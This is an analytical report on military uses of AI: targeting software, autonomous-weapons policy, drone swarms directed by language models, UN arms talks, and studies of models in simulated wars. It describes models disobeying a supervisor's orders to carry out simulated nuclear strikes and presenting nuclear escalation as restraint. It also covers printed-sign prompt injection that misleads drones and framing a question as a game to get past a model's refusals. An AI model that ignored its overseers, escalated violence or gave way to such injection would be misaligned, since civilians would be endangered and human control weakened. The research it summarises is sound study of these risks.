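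An army could measure the problem in an exercise. It could plant known errors in a target list, such as a clinic recorded as a fuel store, and count how many the reviewers find when they have 30 minutes per target and when they have five. Half the reviewers could see Maven's ranking and half only the raw files. If those who saw the ranking found fewer errors, commanders would know how many more errors reviewers miss when they see it and how much extra time they need to make up the difference.

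### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

The case for AI in targeting starts with how poorly people do it. Before the Minab strike, they did not pass on the 2019 note and left the database entry unchanged through several reviews. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the same error, because software can take in much more material and an internet search alone could have prevented the strike. He compares the issue to self-driving cars, whose rare accidents get far more attention than the many crashes that human drivers cause. Some targeting experts also expect fewer errors if the military connects its databases and lets AI check them.

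This is a good argument about what the technology could do, but the record so far gives it little support. Shabibi, writing in The Intercept in partnership with Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to the headline, civilian deaths rose when the military adopted AI, but a rise alone would not prove that the software was responsible, since the number and kind of strikes also affect the toll. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing how often it hits the wrong target with and without Maven in similar operations.

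Faster targeting also differs from a safer car because it lets a military attack many more places, whereas a safer car does not usually make people drive ten times as far. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets with a 1% error rate and hits 10 wrong ones. If better software halves the error rate but triples the number of targets, the force hits 15 wrong ones. Lawfare makes the related point that AI can magnify old sources of error by quickly spreading the effects of bad data.

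Defenders of the faster pace can argue that it saves lives. Two people familiar with Maven's use told The Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which may protect people on the American side and civilians whom Iranian missiles would have hit. It could also shorten the campaign. Whether the extra targets contributed to these benefits depends on what they were. Hitting a launcher that is about to fire is much more likely to help than hitting a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

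Speed had little military value in the strike on the Minab school because the building was not going to move. If an analyst had needed another day to identify it, the United States could have waited and lost almost nothing. The case for deciding quickly is strongest for moving targets, which are also the hardest for people to check. A sensible rule would be to use software to find fixed sites faster and spend the time saved on checking them.

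Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, doubts that this will happen by itself. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and he called targeting a dying career field, one he could barely find people for as early as 2017. Automation makes it easier to leave those posts empty because it lets a small team produce a long list of targets. Checking that list still takes people who know what a naval base looks like and are free to say that a building inside it has a different use.

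## Weapons that select and attack without a person

A person gave the final approval in the Minab strike. A fully autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person once someone has activated it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses a nearly identical definition. Anthropic's second red line rules out the use of its models in such weapons.

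A weapon is fully autonomous only if it selects its own targets, so a missile that chases a tank through smoke does not qualify if a soldier picked that tank. Israel's Harpy drone is much simpler but arguably meets the definition. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

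### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, though software may find and rank the candidates, time the shot and guide the missile. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person watches and can stop an attack.

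The directive requires only that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human decision for every attack, although people often assume it does. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander might satisfy the directive by deciding where a weapon may search and for how long, and leaving each attack to the software. When the current version came out, an official said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

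The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or to break off or request instructions. The military must test the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions off, and the technology must be explainable to the people responsible for it.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Emil Michael, as the Pentagon's research chief, is one of the three at the first stage. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

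The review has several exceptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

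The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's rules was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval alone does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

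Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not said this directly. Just Security also found no reports of such a weapon in use.

### Why most of these weapons do not use a language model

A weapon that recognises targets must do so quickly, on a small computer and often without a radio link, whereas frontier models usually run in data centres. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in the five seconds a distant model might take to reply, and it will get no reply if the enemy jams the link. Image-recognition software that fits on the drone can check each video frame for tanks without generating any text. The Harpy needs even simpler software, because it detects the signals that a working radar emits.

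Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly uses onboard sensors and AI to find and attack targets without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, pilots selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and home in on those targets after losing contact with the pilots. Neither case is evidence that a weapon used a language model.

Language models are more useful for coordinating many drones than for operating each one. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical strike in Ukraine by a single small drone occupies three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Orchestration software assigns their tasks, keeps them from colliding and tracks which unit owns each one. Fujimoto and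 Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors already sell applications that assign tasks to drones automatically. They expect frontier models to be added to such tools because the contractors have formed partnerships with the models' developers.

### The contest for voice-directed swarms

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for orchestration software that takes orders in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit ran it with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new office for drones and other uncrewed systems. Bloomberg reported that the six-month contest would move in stages from software to live tests. Later stages would include sharing information about targets, and the last would cover missions from launch to termination.

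An operator might say, "Send four drones to search the wood north of the river, keep two over the bridge, and don't cross the railway." Speech software transcribes this, and a language model turns the text into a list of tasks, each with an area, a number of drones and any limits. Ordinary planning software then checks batteries and distances and assigns drones to the areas, and each drone's autopilot flies it. The language model may also summarise the drones' reports.

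Most of the danger at this stage comes from mistakes in the list of tasks. A simple program can reject any route that crosses the railway, but only if the model has recorded the railway as a boundary. Some orders are ambiguous. "Take care of the truck by the bridge" could mean watch it, protect it or destroy it. The software could show the operator the tasks on a map before any drone moves, much as pilots read instructions back to a control tower. An operator under fire may not want to wait the few seconds this takes.

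According to Bloomberg, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the contest, and OpenAI's models were part of other teams' bids. OpenAI's role was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded flying the drones, integrating weapons and choosing targets. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, which the Pentagon did not select, so its objection was not to drone swarms as such. Under that proposal, Claude would have translated a commander's intent and coordinated the drones, with people able to monitor and stop them, but would not have made targeting or weapons decisions.

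### Four uses, from a summary to a shot

The same unit at the river could use a language model in four ways, each closer to a fully autonomous weapon than the last.

First, the model summarises sensor reports, for example that three vehicles are approaching the bridge. The summary may omit that one of them looks like an ambulance, but an officer can still watch the video, and the software cannot fire a weapon.

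Next, the model translates the operator's command for the swarm, as in the contest. If it mistranslates the command, armed drones may go to the wrong place, but the operator still selects their targets.

In the third use, the model proposes a target. It marks the second vehicle as a missile carrier and prompts an operator to approve or refuse a strike. This raises the same problems of hurried approval that arose with Maven. Directive 3000.09 treats this kind of weapon as semi-autonomous.

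Finally, the model classifies the vehicle as a missile carrier, determines that it meets the conditions for an attack, and fires. The D.C. Circuit appeals court described this possibility in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its September ruling against the company. It wrote that Claude could be deployed so that it identifies a military target, determines that the criteria for attack are met and "launches a weapon strike".

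International humanitarian law does not forbid any of the four as a category. Its duties fall on the people who plan and carry out an attack, whichever tools they use. The Pentagon requires a senior review for the fourth but not the third, and bans neither. Anthropic refuses to support the fourth. OpenAI's terms depend on where law and Pentagon policy require human control.

In practice the second use can turn into the fourth without any change of software. An operator who says "destroy that tank" has selected the target, but an operator who says "destroy any tank that crosses the bridge" leaves the selection to the machines, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon even though a person spoke the order. The directive is fairly clear that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but that a general class, such as one model of tank, does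 not.

Events after launch can also make it unclear whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that a scout had seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander is responsible if the drones pick the wrong vehicles.

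Human approval may be little more than a setting that a weapon's owner can change. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the owner dropped that requirement, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that commands the drones, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. This would close a gap. In the fourth use, a language model might choose the vehicle while a drone that has no selection software delivers the explosive. A reviewer who examined only the drone would find a guided munition that flies to a target it has been given. Just Security also considers it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong in the directive's categories.

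### Are the models reliable enough?

Anthropic opposes the fourth use mainly on grounds of reliability. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

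Published tests of language models controlling machines give this argument some support, though they are old for the field. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands, such as finding a package and delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot completed 95%. The models had particular trouble planning routes with several steps. They did not steer the wheels directly, so most failures were in judgement about space and people. Current models would very likely score higher.

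A second test is closer to combat because it has an adversary. Burbano and colleagues, in *CHAI* (2025), placed printed signs, a visual form of prompt injection, where a drone's or car's camera would see them. The signs misled a drone's object-tracking system in up to about 95% of attempts, and a drone looking for a safe place to land in up to about 68%. An army that learned which words confuse the other side's drones could paint them on its trucks. Better models may resist the signs in this test, but an enemy will keep trying new ones.

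Neither test involved a weapon or a model that a military had prepared for the task. The tests show that fluent answers on a screen do not guarantee sound decisions in a physical place, but they do not rule out that a current model could do the job.

Showing that a model is reliable enough would take a great deal of testing. To be 95% confident that it attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 decisions, a tester would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Each trial would have to resemble the battlefield, including an enemy who changes tactics during the fighting. Much of this testing would have to be repeated for a replacement model, and frontier models change every few months. Narrower software at least has to be tested in fewer situations.

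The stakes are also too high to learn from mistakes during use, as staff at Transportation Command did with the apps. Drones that run the same model would share its errors, so they could all misjudge a vehicle before a supervisor understands what is happening.

Some of the Pentagon's requirements would be hard for a language model to meet. The directive calls for technology that the responsible staff can audit and explain, but researchers can only partly explain how a large model reaches an answer. It also calls for proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz think current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will manage risks reliably in military settings.

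### The Pentagon's replies

A Pentagon spokesman said in February 2026 that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. This may well be sincere, but "involvement" is broader than "selection". A person who enters a search area and launches 50 drones is involved, even if the drones choose every target. The statement therefore does not rule out the fourth use as Anthropic defines it.

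The Pentagon is investing in autonomy. Its Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in late 2025, received $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the command's planners received a list of near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of this shows an intention to remove people from decisions to attack, since much of the money would buy drones that people direct.

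Another reply is that commanders, not a software company, should judge when a weapon is ready. They know the mission, the enemy and the alternatives, and a slightly unreliable drone may still be better than sending in a platoon. They also answer for the result. Nguyen and Horowitz noted that the June memorandum keeps responsibility for AI within the chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators.

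But commanders depend on others to tell them how a model fails. The developer knows the most about its training and test results, and the commander knows the conditions in which it will operate, so neither can judge readiness alone. The warnings reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike suggest that wartime pressure is another reason for caution. The directive's senior review is designed to keep people who are in a hurry from making the decision, but the waiver for urgent need weakens that review when time is short.

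The third reply concerns rivals. In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS argues that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, so waiting has a downside. But it says elsewhere in the same paper that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. The public evidence fits the second description better, because claims about Russia's V2U drone come largely from Ukrainian intelligence.

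Even if Russia has such weapons, the United States does not necessarily need a language model to select targets. The military could respond to the V2U with narrower software or with defences against it. Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a machine decide, because people may have only seconds to respond. The directive already exempts many such systems from senior review. CSIS itself recommends gaining experience in training and exercises, which is compatible with Amodei's offer of joint research.

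### If the models improve

The reliability argument holds only until models become reliable enough, and Amodei's wording allows for this. As models improve, the dispute will shift from whether they make mistakes to how many are acceptable and who measures them. "Better than a person" would be a natural standard, since soldiers also kill people by mistake, but it depends on which person, with how much time and information. A model might make fewer mistakes than an exhausted private at midnight and still make more than an analyst with a fresh satellite image. As with faster targeting, a lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths.

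Supporters of the moral objection hold that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, even if it would choose correctly every time, because it cannot grasp what it means to take a life or feel responsible for having done so. Their opponents hold that what happens to the victims matters more than who or what makes the decision. If a machine would kill two bystanders where soldiers would kill five, they argue, insisting on soldiers means three more people die. Better evidence about accuracy cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much accuracy matters.

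Experience of war does not make everyone trust machines more. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes about fighting with a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgment, while acknowledging in the title that it can fail badly.

Another concern grows as the technology improves. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government considering such an order has to take that into account. A swarm that reliably obeys removes this constraint. Amodei touched on this when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. More testing would not address this concern, but it is a reason to limit who controls such weapons.

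### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva was the last obvious chance to begin negotiating one in time, but it ended on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations.

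The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so either country could block a stronger text, although Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority of states in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

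*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the final night. Most states had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

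The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will now have to seek them elsewhere. The result commits governments to working on a text rather than just holding another round of discussion, but the countries that weakened the mandate can veto whatever the experts produce.

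A treaty would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether an Altius drone waits for an operator's approval, and its owner could change that setting after the inspection. Governments could still require tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack, though a state would have to be willing to show them.

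Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus system, as states did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. If the United States did stay out, a contract that allows "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon use a language model in an autonomous weapon once its own reviewers approved.

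## Advice in a crisis: language models in simulated wars

Advising leaders in a crisis may be among the most dangerous military uses of language models, because a leader may be deciding whether to start a war or use a nuclear weapon, and neither can be undone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a model that only writes advice, since it fires nothing and a leader can ignore it.

Suppose radar operators report missiles flying towards a capital. The president has ten minutes, and an aide asks a model to summarise the warning and list the options. The model lists three: bomb the launch sites, bomb the enemy's headquarters, or threaten a nuclear strike. It leaves out the best option, which is to wait two minutes for a second radar to confirm the report. The president is still free to decide, but automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will ask what is missing from the list.

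No public evidence shows a government taking nuclear advice from a language model, and Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that no one proposes letting a model make nuclear decisions. But the Pentagon already uses models to draft operational plans through Thunderforge. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes one likely next step, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how the commander could deter an attack. Researchers cannot watch a model advise in a real nuclear crisis, so they study simulated ones.

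### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, published one of the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a series of games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Over the 21 games, which had 329 turns in total, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

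Payne based the two invented countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army. In one of his seven scenarios, allies are watching to see whether their protector backs down. Two others set a rising power against a declining one, with Alpha and Beta switching roles from one scenario to the other. The other four have deadlines of 12 to 20 turns: a race for rare minerals, a standoff over a territory, a fear that the enemy is about to strike first, and a threat to overthrow the government.

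Every turn had three phases. The model first reflected on the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent's announcements and how good its own judgement was. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time.

The moves formed a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and a ninth returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The higher steps ran from diplomatic and economic pressure through conventional war, nuclear threats and tactical nuclear strikes on military targets to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the steps but no numbers. The side that moved higher on the ladder generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

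Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, even a threat, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of raising the move by one to three steps. Only the side whose move was raised knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling the opponent, but none did.

### Turn 19

Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how the phases work together. They were playing the scenario in which defeat meant the end of the government, with a limit of 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 was losing by then. On turn 18 it had announced a nuclear threat but carried out only conventional operations.

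Gemini noted this gap between words and actions in its reflection and forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 forecast that Gemini would expand its use of nuclear weapons. It then announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and this time it chose the move it had announced. In its private explanation, it described the strikes as "a controlled but decisive matching move" that would avoid population centres and force a halt before turn 20. The accident rule then raised the move by three steps, to an attack on the capital and population centres, and the game ended.

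That explanation proposed using several nuclear weapons against an opponent that could retaliate with its own. Because it presented this as restraint, a leader who received it as advice might have found it reassuring.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Each model made 14 appearances, where a game against itself counts as two. The results are the share of those appearances in which the model reached each level.

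| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes both accidental and deliberate nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step and an accident escalated it. Gemini reached it once, deliberately, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario. Some of Payne's footnotes nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen full nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the paper for glossing over the difference. The criticism is fair, because a model that chooses to destroy cities and a model that takes too little account of accidents need different remedies.

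Most people heard the figure of 95%, which two sources described differently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reported that they threatened to use them in 95%. Payne's paper contains both figures. It reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

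But he counts every move above a certain step as tactical use, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. The paper mentions three cases in which such a threat did not have its full effect on territory, which under the rules means that nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. So the share of games with a nuclear explosion may be somewhat below 95%, though it was clearly high.

Nuclear weapons also rarely made the other side back down. The appendix lists 28 moves at this level that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only four.

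Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how the models played, especially GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. By contrast, Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat.

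Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Two of the four deadline scenarios also threatened the country or its government with destruction, which might explain the nuclear strikes. But the race for minerals carried no such threat, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. This evidence makes it likely that the deadlines had a real effect, so a model that looks cautious when tested without a deadline may not be a cautious adviser in a crisis.

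In Payne's 21 games, no model used any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture. The least aggressive move they made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of cases. Payne claims that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, which slightly overstates the result, because an army that has advanced and then goes back to its start line has withdrawn. Still, a human government that is losing usually considers a ceasefire, and these models never proposed one as a move.

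Newer models have since replaced all three, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when the paper came out. The percentages therefore describe those particular models and don't predict what a current one would recommend.

### The 2024 study and two simple remedies

Payne's results resemble those of an earlier study. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. In their account of the study, Elbaum and Panter report that every model escalated at first, that none de-escalated over the course of a game, and that the jumps in escalation were unpredictable. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers.

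Fujimoto and Benz point out that violent moves were much less common than peaceful ones in that study, and that nuclear strikes were rare outliers. They also summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models. Some of the models carried out simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and those with better reasoning were no safer. Such disobedience would matter more in an agent than in an adviser, because an adviser's superior can still reject the advice.

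Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, drew a more hopeful lesson. They thought that much of the escalation came from careless use, so they repeated Rivera's game with two changes that any staff officer could make. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and added a few dozen words to the instructions.

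The experiments used a single small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version of the game ten times. Each action scored between −2 points, for steps such as peace talks, and 60 points, for nuclear attack. With no changes, the average score per nation was 6.37. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the score by 38%, and a temperature close to zero cut it by 48%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Asking the model to think about how to balance its goals against the risks cut it by 28%, and asking it to think about ways to de-escalate cut it by 57%.

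There were no nuclear strikes with the de-escalation prompt, but they were already rare in the original version, which averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six across all ten games. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version, but more slowly.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They argue that Mistral 7B was a hard test because it had less safety training than the models most officials would use. That is plausible, but a remedy that works on a small model may be less effective on a large one, or unnecessary, and finding out would require testing the large model.

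Lowering a model's temperature also makes its answers more predictable, but not necessarily more careful. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on crisis questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

Elbaum and Panter note that their game has no way to record whether a nation achieved its aims, so the study did not measure what nations lost through restraint. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage of this until it lost. Its restraint may still have been good judgement, since losing a disputed province is far better than a nuclear war. But if an aide had told a model to prefer de-escalation, a leader would want to know, because the advice would otherwise look like a neutral reading of the situation.

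### Which targets the models chose

A crisis adviser may also have to suggest what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts Rivera's game to test whether models respect the rules that protect civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each simulation was an air war among six invented nations, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30.

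Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase, and five were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. The other five were on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which both soldiers and civilians need. The law of armed conflict has no such middle category. A bridge is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage.

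Drinkall counted the civilian strikes and the dual-use strikes in each simulation. To estimate the harm, Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the past ten years: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall then calculated the average for all such strikes and the highest figure in each simulation. Estimating harm by expected deaths comes from US military practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike that planners expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president.

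| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Expected deaths per strike averaged 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to how often the models hit civilian targets.

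In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions. A program that picked actions at random would hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation, while Llama averaged between three and four and Gemini fewer than one. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time but not reliably, and a low average does not offset the harm of bombing a hospital.

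When models give military advice, their proposals to strike civilian targets may be a smaller problem than their proposals to strike targets that might have military uses. Any military lawyer would immediately reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, but before deciding whether to bomb a railway station, someone has to find out who uses it, what its loss would do to the enemy and how many people would be on the platform. The models made around 15 proposals of this second kind in every simulation, and in a fast war each would need an answer.

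Drinkall acknowledges that making strikes half of the available actions may have encouraged aggression, and that the death figures can be used to compare models but not to predict real casualties. Drinkall also notes that all three models are out of date.

### What can a game show?

The simulations may reveal little about the advice a model would give to a real government. The models' training data include war novels, strategy games and decades of Cold War theory, so a model asked to play the leader of a nuclear power may continue the kind of story in which such leaders go to war.

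In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Several refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. When Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic board game, all nine models took part.

In this game only one side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Even when their side was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Sonnet never launched when prompted in Japanese. In a separate test with English instructions, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%.

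The role-play objection is weaker for military use than it first appears, because armed forces also ask models to play games. Thunderforge's work, for example, includes testing plans against a simulated enemy. A staff officer can also call a real question an exercise to get an answer from a reluctant model. If calling a situation a game changes a model's advice, the model is a flawed adviser, whatever the reason for the change.

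The instructions are a more serious problem. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations", so a model that launched was arguably following instructions. The scoring also encouraged escalation, because a model gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and deaths did not affect the score. Making a concession could only lose territory, which may explain why no model made one.

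Two observations support Payne. According to Common Dreams, the models showed little sign of horror at all-out nuclear war even though they had been reminded how devastating it would be. Also, the instructions probably raised the rates a good deal, but they did not determine the outcome and cannot account for the differences between models. In that same first-strike scenario, Claude opened by returning to the start line, explaining that the intelligence had significant gaps, while Gemini reached full nuclear war by turn 4. The scenario about watching allies did not mention nuclear weapons, yet the game between Claude and GPT-5.2 still ended in a nuclear attack on a homeland military base.

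Small samples limit what one can conclude about those differences. The evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines is 12 games, of which it lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would have been about a 3% chance of none falling in the four without a deadline. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a few more games could still change the size of the effect considerably.

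Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, took a quantitative approach. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises. The team varied which country the model was advising and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each question stood alone, so no opponent reacted. Scale AI is the lead company on Thunderforge and has an interest in the results of such tests, but these results were not favorable to the technology.

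No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were far more common, and the combined share of answers recommending threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

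GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers for Jensen and colleagues, crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its appearances, and launched every time in Touchent's English-language game. Part of the gap depends on whether a study counts single answers or whole games. A model that used a nuclear weapon on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games. The rest must come from differences in the rules, the opponents and the wording. A government therefore can't rely on any single percentage to predict how often a model would recommend nuclear war.

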